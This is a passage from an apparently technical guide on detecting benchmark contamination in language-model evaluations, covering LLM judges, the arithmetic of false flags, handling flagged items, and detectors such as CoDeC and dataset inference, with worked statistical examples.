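The builder should also label each match by type, because researchers disagree about which types matter. Singh and colleagues, for example, count a copy of a factual question as contamination but regard other passages stating the fact as probably legitimate training material. Separate labels for copies, statements of the finding, partial clues and analogies such as the foreign-word experiment let users apply whichever definition of contamination suits their purpose.

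The builder can test a judge on passages with known answers before relying on it. NVIDIA's developers altered benchmark questions in 13 ways and checked how many their system could trace back to the original. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it traced 93.2% of the paraphrases, 79.4% of the translations and 65.0% of the versions that stated the problem more generally. The judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same domains.

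When Spiesberger and colleagues checked their first judge against pairs they had labelled by hand, they found a much higher false-flag rate, up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, depending on how closely these were related to the test problem. The judge recognised at least 96% of the duplicates that stated the same task. Where the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. A builder working on neuroscience could measure both kinds of error by writing psychology-style restatements of 50 findings and mixing them with passages that only discuss the same subjects.

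### How many flags are real?

When real matches are rare, even a judge with a low false-flag rate can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, and the builder judges the 100 closest candidates for each item in each of four corpora, which makes 400 × 100 × 4 = 160,000 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are real matches, there are 1,600 real matches and 158,400 other pairs. A judge that catches 80% of the real matches and wrongly flags 5.5% of the other pairs will flag 1,280 real matches and 8,712 false ones, so only about 13% of its flags are real.

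In general, if $p$ is the share of pairs that are real, $s$ the share of real matches that the judge catches and $f$ its false-flag rate, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

A second judge with the same error rates can then recheck the flagged pairs. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it keeps 80% of the 1,280 real matches and 5.5% of the 8,712 false ones, and the share of flagged pairs that are real matches rises to about 68%.

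The last column of the table gives the chance that an item with no real matches still gets at least one flag. The share of real flags does not show this problem.

| Judges who must agree | Real matches flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,280 | 8,712 | 13% | Almost 100% |
| Two | 1,024 | 479 | 68% | 70% |
| Three | 819 | 26 | 97% | 6% |

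Each item has 400 chances to be falsely flagged, so even after two judges, 70% of the clean items would still be flagged. If the builder deleted every flagged item at that point, the benchmark would lose most of its clean items.

Stricter judging also loses real matches. Two judges together miss 36% of them, and would miss an item with a single leak just as often. This matters less for a finding that many papers repeat, since the judges would miss an item with four real matches less than 2% of the time.

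The 1% in this example is an assumption, and it is optimistic to assume that the judges are independent. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran their first judge ten times on the same pairs, it mostly gave the same answers, so running it again would repeat most of its mistakes. Their second judge came from the same developer and also saw the first one's reasoning, with a warning that it might be wrong. A builder would do better to use a model from another developer and hide the first verdict from it.

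People should read the remaining pairs. In the example, two judges leave 1,503 pairs, which would take one person about 50 hours at two minutes each. Reading every pair the first judge flagged would take more than 330 hours.

The same arithmetic weakens the CodeForces result. The judges considered up to 500 pairs for each of 468 problems, or as many as 234,000 pairs in total. Spiesberger and colleagues report 1,150 confirmed duplicates, about half of one per cent of that maximum. If both judges wrongly accepted a similar share of the unrelated pairs, false flags could account for all 1,150. The first judge flagged none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, which is reassuring, but there were only 23 of them. The MBPP result is much less vulnerable to false flags because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates.

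### What to do with a flagged item

Deleting the item is the simplest response, and it makes sense if the question and its answer are already online. But deleting items because their findings appear in a related field can distort the benchmark. In the earlier example, psychology papers expose 40% of the sleep questions and 5% of the ion-channel questions. If the benchmark began with 100 of each, deleting the exposed ones would leave 60 and 95. A model that scores 80% on sleep and 60% on ion channels would drop from 70% to 67.7% overall, although its abilities had not changed.

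The builder can correct for this by giving each subfield its original weight. But the 60 remaining sleep questions would probably concern more obscure findings than the 40 removed, and weighting can't correct for that. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar pattern in CodeForces, where easier problems were more likely to have duplicates, so deleting every problem with a duplicate would make the test harder as well as less contaminated.

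Rewriting the question helps if models may have memorised its wording, but not if they have learned the finding. A model trained on the review can answer any clear version of the cedar question. The builder would have to ask about something the review leaves out, such as a secondary result of the same study, and then search for that result too.

Newer sources protect better against leakage, as they did for BrainBench, but a new paper may repeat an experiment that psychologists ran years ago. The protection also ends once later models are trained on those sources. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks continually or drawing the questions from a growing pool. That would suit a benchmark built from abstracts, because journals keep publishing new ones, but scores from different years would be harder to compare.

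Keeping the items private prevents developers from training on them and stops agents with web access from looking them up during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* describes an agent that found the answer to a clinical question online and gave its prediction without reasoning through the case. But the literature behind the questions would still be public, so the review of the cedar study would leak just as much. A builder who wants to keep the items private should run the embedding model and the judge on their own computers, or at least check what an outside provider does with the text.

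The remaining option is to keep the flagged items and publish scores with and without them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for adjusted scores of this kind to become routine, though its own adjustment gives no credit for leaked items. Giving no credit would be too harsh here, because a psychology paper that contains the answer may not have been in a particular model's training data, and a model that did train on it may not have learned the finding.

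Singh and colleagues used the difference between the two scores as their estimated performance gain. For the biggest Llama 1 model, they put it at about 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the method and cut-off that showed contamination most clearly. Human scores on the same items can only partly show whether the flagged questions are simply easier, because neuroscientists may also know the famous findings best.

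For most specialised benchmarks, the best policy is probably to replace copied questions with new ones from the same subfield, keep the items whose findings appear elsewhere, and label those items by type of match. Publishing separate scores for each subfield then takes almost no extra work, and the labels remain useful if someone later shows which types of match raise scores.

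## What can be tested when the training data are hidden?

A search of psychology papers shows which findings a model could have learned, but not which it did. Checking that directly requires the model's training data, which developers rarely release. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2024, none of the ten top-ranked models on one public leaderboard had a disclosed training corpus. Outside researchers can study such models only through their answers and, in some cases, the probabilities they assign to tokens.

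Most tests based on token probabilities measure how familiar a text is to a model, which is a poor guide to whether the model has learned a particular finding. Comparing scores is more informative, but it requires hundreds of items and a suitable second model or benchmark.

### Does another item from the same set help?

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* presents a test called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. A model usually predicts a test item better after reading another item from the same dataset, because the other item shows it the format, style and vocabulary. If the model trained on the dataset, it already knows these things, and the extra item may interfere with what it has memorised. CoDeC has four steps:

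1. Calculate the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of an item $x$ on its own.
2. Put another item, chosen at random from the same dataset, in front of $x$ and calculate the average for $x$ again. Leave out its first ten tokens, where the switch between texts disturbs the model.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get the change in confidence, $\Delta(x)$.
4. Repeat this for all $N$ items and find the share for which confidence fell:

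$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a neuroscience benchmark has 100 questions. On the first, the average log-probability rises from −2.30 to −2.20, so $\Delta = +0.10$ and the question counts as 0. On the second, it falls from −2.10 to −2.25, so $\Delta = -0.15$ and the question counts as 1. If the average log-probability falls on 65 questions, the score is 65%, regardless of the size of each fall. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way.

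CoDeC's developers treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and a score below 60% as no evidence of it. Scores in between, like this one, are ambiguous. When the developers tested CoDeC on models with public training data, datasets that a model had trained on scored higher than unseen ones in 99.9% of comparisons. The figure was 89.6% for a compression-based ratio like the one Luo and colleagues used to look for memorised BrainBench abstracts. But many of the unseen datasets, which included a server log and a meeting transcript, were very different from the training data, so the two were fairly easy to tell apart.

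The developers also ran a transfer test, which is the part most relevant to related fields. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model, on MMLU and measured its CoDeC scores on other datasets. The score was high for MMLU questions left out of the fine-tuning. It rose slightly for other question-and-answer benchmarks, which resemble MMLU in format and style, but stayed far below the level that suggests contamination. It didn't rise at all for books. The results were almost the same when they fine-tuned the model on the related datasets and tested it on MMLU.

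These datasets were related mainly in form, whereas psychology papers and a neuroscience exam are related in content. A model that learned the cedar result from the psychology review would not have learned the exam's format from it. Seeing another exam question first would therefore probably raise the model's confidence on the cedar question, and CoDeC would count that question as clean. A low CoDeC score is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't trained on the benchmark itself, but it is little help in judging whether findings leaked.

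A moderately high score is just as hard to interpret, because datasets that a model has never seen can score up to 60%. One reason is that the model may have trained on similar text. Among the unseen datasets, Amazon reviews, news articles and a book from Project Gutenberg scored highest for models trained on The Pile, which contains many books and web pages. A benchmark made of abstracts, like BrainBench, might also score fairly high for any model trained on many scientific abstracts. An unseen dataset can also score higher if its items have little in common, because the extra item then acts as noise and often lowers the model's confidence.

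The developers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers. An outlier may still have a cause other than leakage. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its tuning for chat had made it bad at predicting ordinary text.

### An audit of three detectors

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC, LLM Dataset Inference and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference on datasets whose role in training was known. LLM Dataset Inference combines several signals, such as the model's loss on each text, to test whether a suspect dataset looks more like training data than a reference set the model has not seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference works similarly but uses a language model to write the reference set.

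The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). This counts CoDeC's ambiguous scores as failures, which is a little harsh. But the audit's tables imply that the models had not trained on the data in about two-thirds of the cases, so always answering "not trained on" would have been more accurate than using the detectors.

A mismatched reference set caused some of the false alarms. OLMo 2's developers trained it on the training questions from GSM8K but not on those from MMLU or DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test questions as the reference set. LLM Dataset Inference correctly detected the GSM8K training questions, but it also flagged those from MMLU and DROP for all three sizes of OLMo 2. The method works only if the two sets are alike in everything except whether the model has seen them, and the training and test questions probably also differed in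 difficulty or style.

Text from a related field could easily cause the same mistake. Suppose a researcher uses ion-channel questions as the reference to test whether a model was trained on a set of sleep questions. Psychology papers would have made the vocabulary of sleep research more familiar to the model, so the sleep questions might look like training data even if the model was never trained on them.

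Fu and colleagues showed this effect with perplexity. When Pythia's training texts came from a subject with low perplexity and the unseen texts from one with high perplexity, perplexity seemed to identify training data well. When they reversed the subjects, it did worse than guessing. Within a single subject, none of the methods they tried did much better than chance on pre-training data. Some detected fine-tuning data very well, with an AUC of up to 99.4% on one medical dataset. A psychology paper that appeared once in a model's pre-training data is therefore much harder to detect than an exam used to fine-tune the model.

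Of the other two detectors, CoDeC gave high scores both to text that Pythia had trained on and to held-out text from the same sources, so it was right only half the time. Its developers had reported a clear separation for Qwen 2.5, which scored 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test questions, but Zarzecki and colleagues found no such clear separation for OLMo 2. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs a lot of text to generate a convincing reference set. It was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 documents per dataset and in 23 of 32 with far more, but few specialised benchmarks have even 2,000 items.

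On medical exams, the closest case to a specialised benchmark, LLM Dataset Inference was right 18 times out of 28. It produced no false alarms, but in all seven medical models it failed to detect the training questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams.

Researchers can check whether two sets match by training a classifier to tell them apart from the text alone. If the classifier succeeds, the sets differ in ways that have nothing to do with the suspect model's training. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends randomly dividing one pool of items before anyone trains on it, or commissioning a new set that closely matches the old one. Few benchmark builders have done either, though they could keep a random half of their items private from the start.

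Access to a model's internal activations doesn't remove the problem. Braun tried to use them to detect contamination and corrected for differences between the two sets of text, but the correction was very uncertain. When he accounted for that uncertainty, the p-value of his one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method failed to detect contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

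### How many items does an audit need?

A detector may find nothing because a benchmark is clean or because the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out when an audit could succeed. Let $\alpha$ be the share of items that the model saw in training and $m$ the number of items in the audit. The signal strength $e$ is the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. What matters is the product $\alpha e \sqrt{m}$. An audit with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting contamination only if the share of seen items is at least about

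$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

The table shows this smallest detectable share.

| Signal strength | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Undetectable | Undetectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | Almost 100% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

In the earlier example, psychology papers exposed 40% of the sleep questions and 5% of the ion-channel questions. With a signal strength of 0.5, an audit would need about 155 sleep questions or about 9,900 ion-channel questions. These figures assume that the auditor knows the detector's average score for unseen items. Estimating that average from an equally large set of clean questions would double both numbers.

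A leaked finding probably gives a weaker signal than that. Shihab and colleagues continued training a small Pythia model on text that included four copies of each of 200 questions from the SQuAD reading test. They measured how much more familiar those questions became than held-out ones, in roughly the same units as $e$. The difference was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words shuffled. When the training text contained only the answers, it was −0.01, indistinguishable from no effect. There were fewer paraphrases than exact copies, so those two results are only roughly comparable.

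The answers-only result is the most relevant here, because a psychology review also supplies an answer without the question. The comparison is imperfect because SQuAD answers are often just a name or a date, while a review explains the finding. Still, the result suggests that a model can be trained on an answer without the test question becoming any more familiar to it.

The formula also recommended too few items for small audits. Shihab and colleagues tried it on nine combinations of model and text that had passed their checks, and in all nine the recommended number of items gave less than the intended 80% chance of detection. In the eight cases where they could estimate the number needed, it was typically about 1.7 times the recommended number. Simulating the whole test in advance gave better recommendations, but both methods require examples known to be in the model's training data and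 similar examples that are not. An outsider auditing a closed model rarely has either kind.

### Scores before and after a training cut-off

Score comparisons avoid some of these problems because they measure how often a model answers correctly, which leakage is expected to change. The simplest compares a model's accuracy on material from before and after its training cut-off, the date its training data end.

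New questions released after a model's training cut-off can't have been copied into its training data, but they may cover older findings that psychologists had already reviewed. Checking for leaked findings therefore depends on when the results were published. The benchmark's builder could compare the model's accuracy on questions about findings published before the cut-off with its accuracy on questions about later ones. Higher accuracy on the earlier findings would suggest that the model had learned some of the results, though it could have learned them from neuroscience papers instead of psychology reviews.

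Timing might help to separate these two sources. A neuroscience paper can enter the training data as soon as it appears, but psychologists need months or years to cite and review it. Accuracy should therefore increase with the age of the finding if related fields are responsible, and change more sharply at the cut-off if the papers themselves are. Nobody seems to have tested this. Older findings could also be easier because more researchers have repeated them.

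Comparisons of older and newer tests have given mixed results. Fu and colleagues cite studies in which OpenAI's models did better on benchmarks that predated them than on later ones, even after adjustments for difficulty, but also a study in which models didn't necessarily do worse on newer programming tests. CoDeC's developers found that the median scores of six models were 5 to 15 points higher for older mathematics competitions than for ones after the cut-off.

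Differences in topic and difficulty can produce such a gap without any leakage. Braun rules out before-and-after sets for his method because topics and vocabulary change over time. When the measure is accuracy, researchers can partly correct for this by testing another model whose training data predate both sets of findings. If that model shows the same gap, the older findings are probably easier.

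### Rewritten questions and control benchmarks

Another approach is to compare a public benchmark with a new version of it. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) had 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge each rewritten twice without changing the facts or answer. They then subtracted accuracy on the rewrites from accuracy on the originals. Since a rewrite can be slightly harder than the original, they also measured the same gap on private questions that no model could have seen. They found no sign of an advantage on the public wording in five open models.

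They then checked how much contamination this test would miss. They fine-tuned four models on the exact wording of a hundred of the questions and compared accuracy on these with accuracy on similar questions left out of the fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewrites that the models had never seen. Because the test compares originals with rewrites, it would show only the 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the effect, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 113%.

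Comparing a model's scores on the original questions and on rewrites cannot detect a leaked finding, because a model that learned the cedar result from a review can answer a clear rewrite as well as the original. A higher score on the public wording therefore suggests that the questions were copied into the training data, but the lack of a higher score is not evidence for or against leakage from a related field.

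Some researchers change what a task requires, so that a remembered answer is no longer right. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a test on 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's completion rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The modified tasks may also have been harder. Researchers can't apply this method directly to a neuroscience benchmark, because they can't change how an experiment turned out.

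A control benchmark uses entirely new items that test a similar skill. As Opoku and Banahene describe, the makers of GSM1k wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems in some model families and hardly lower in others. The ConStat method also tests reference models on both benchmarks to estimate how large the gap should be without contamination. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, ConStat needs a defensible reference benchmark, and its evidence is statistical, not causal.

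To detect leakage from psychology, a control benchmark would have to cover neuroscience findings that psychologists haven't reported. If it covered the same findings as the public benchmark, both scores would be inflated and the gap between them could be close to zero. Results from unpublished experiments would be ideal. But the gap alone wouldn't show whether the model had learned the findings from psychologists, learned them from neuroscientists or been trained on the public benchmark's questions.

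### Flagged and unflagged items

The last comparison uses the labels from the builder's search. If psychology papers raise scores, a model should score higher on the items whose findings appear in those papers than on the rest. Unlike the other comparisons, this one can focus on a particular related field, and the builder can remove copied questions first.

A simple version measures how much the score changes without the flagged items, which is how Singh and colleagues calculated their estimated performance gain. To check whether such a change is due to chance, *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) also removes the same number of items at random, 100 times. If the score falls further without the flagged items than in any of the random trials, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

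But the flagged items may simply be easier, perhaps because they cover famous findings, and random removal can't correct for that. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) shows in simulations that the bias can also go the other way. If the leaked items are harder than average, the remaining items are too easy to give a fair clean score.

A second model can help correct for difficulty. Suppose model A may have trained on psychology papers and model B did not. Both take the same benchmark, which has 200 flagged and 200 unflagged items.

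| Model | Flagged items | Unflagged items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 60% | 12 pp |
| B, without the related corpus | 55% | 52% | 3 pp |

Model B's 3-point difference can't come from psychology papers, so it is an estimate of how much easier the flagged items are. Subtracting it from model A's 12 points leaves an estimated leakage effect of 9 percentage points on the flagged items. Since these make up half the benchmark, the effect on model A's overall score would be 4.5 points.

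The uncertainty is large. If the four scores came from independent samples of items, the standard error of the estimate would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{200}} \approx 0.069$$

where $p_j$ is each of the four scores as a proportion. The standard error is about 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 22 points. The result is inconclusive, because it is compatible with no leakage and with a very large amount.

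Because both models answered the same items, researchers can pair their answers and count only the items on which the models disagree, since the others don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose they disagree on 50 items in each group. Among the flagged items, A alone is right on 42 and B alone on 8, a lead of 34 items or 17 points. Among the unflagged items, the split is 33 to 17, a lead of 16 items or 8 points. The estimate is still 9 points, but the standard error falls to about 4.8. The confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 18.4, so the paired result still just misses statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the builder would need about 450 items in each group with pairing, or about 910 without it.

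More items would not correct for a badly chosen model B. If B was also trained on less neuroscience than A, it may miss more items about famous findings, which would account for part of the 9 points. If B is much weaker and guesses on most items, it may do equally badly on easy and hard ones, making the correction for difficulty too small. Matching each flagged item with an unflagged one from the same subfield and of similar difficulty would reduce both problems. Researchers should estimate difficulty with several other models that were not trained on the related corpus, because leakage makes an item look easy.

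The hardest part is finding a suitable model B. The GPT-2 models that Luo, Sun and Love trained only on neuroscience papers are a possible choice, but their corpus includes a few journals that also publish psychology, and they are far smaller than the models most people want to test. Training two otherwise identical models, one with psychology papers and one without, would give a fairer comparison, but models small enough to afford might understate the effect on larger ones. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which contamination raised scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion.
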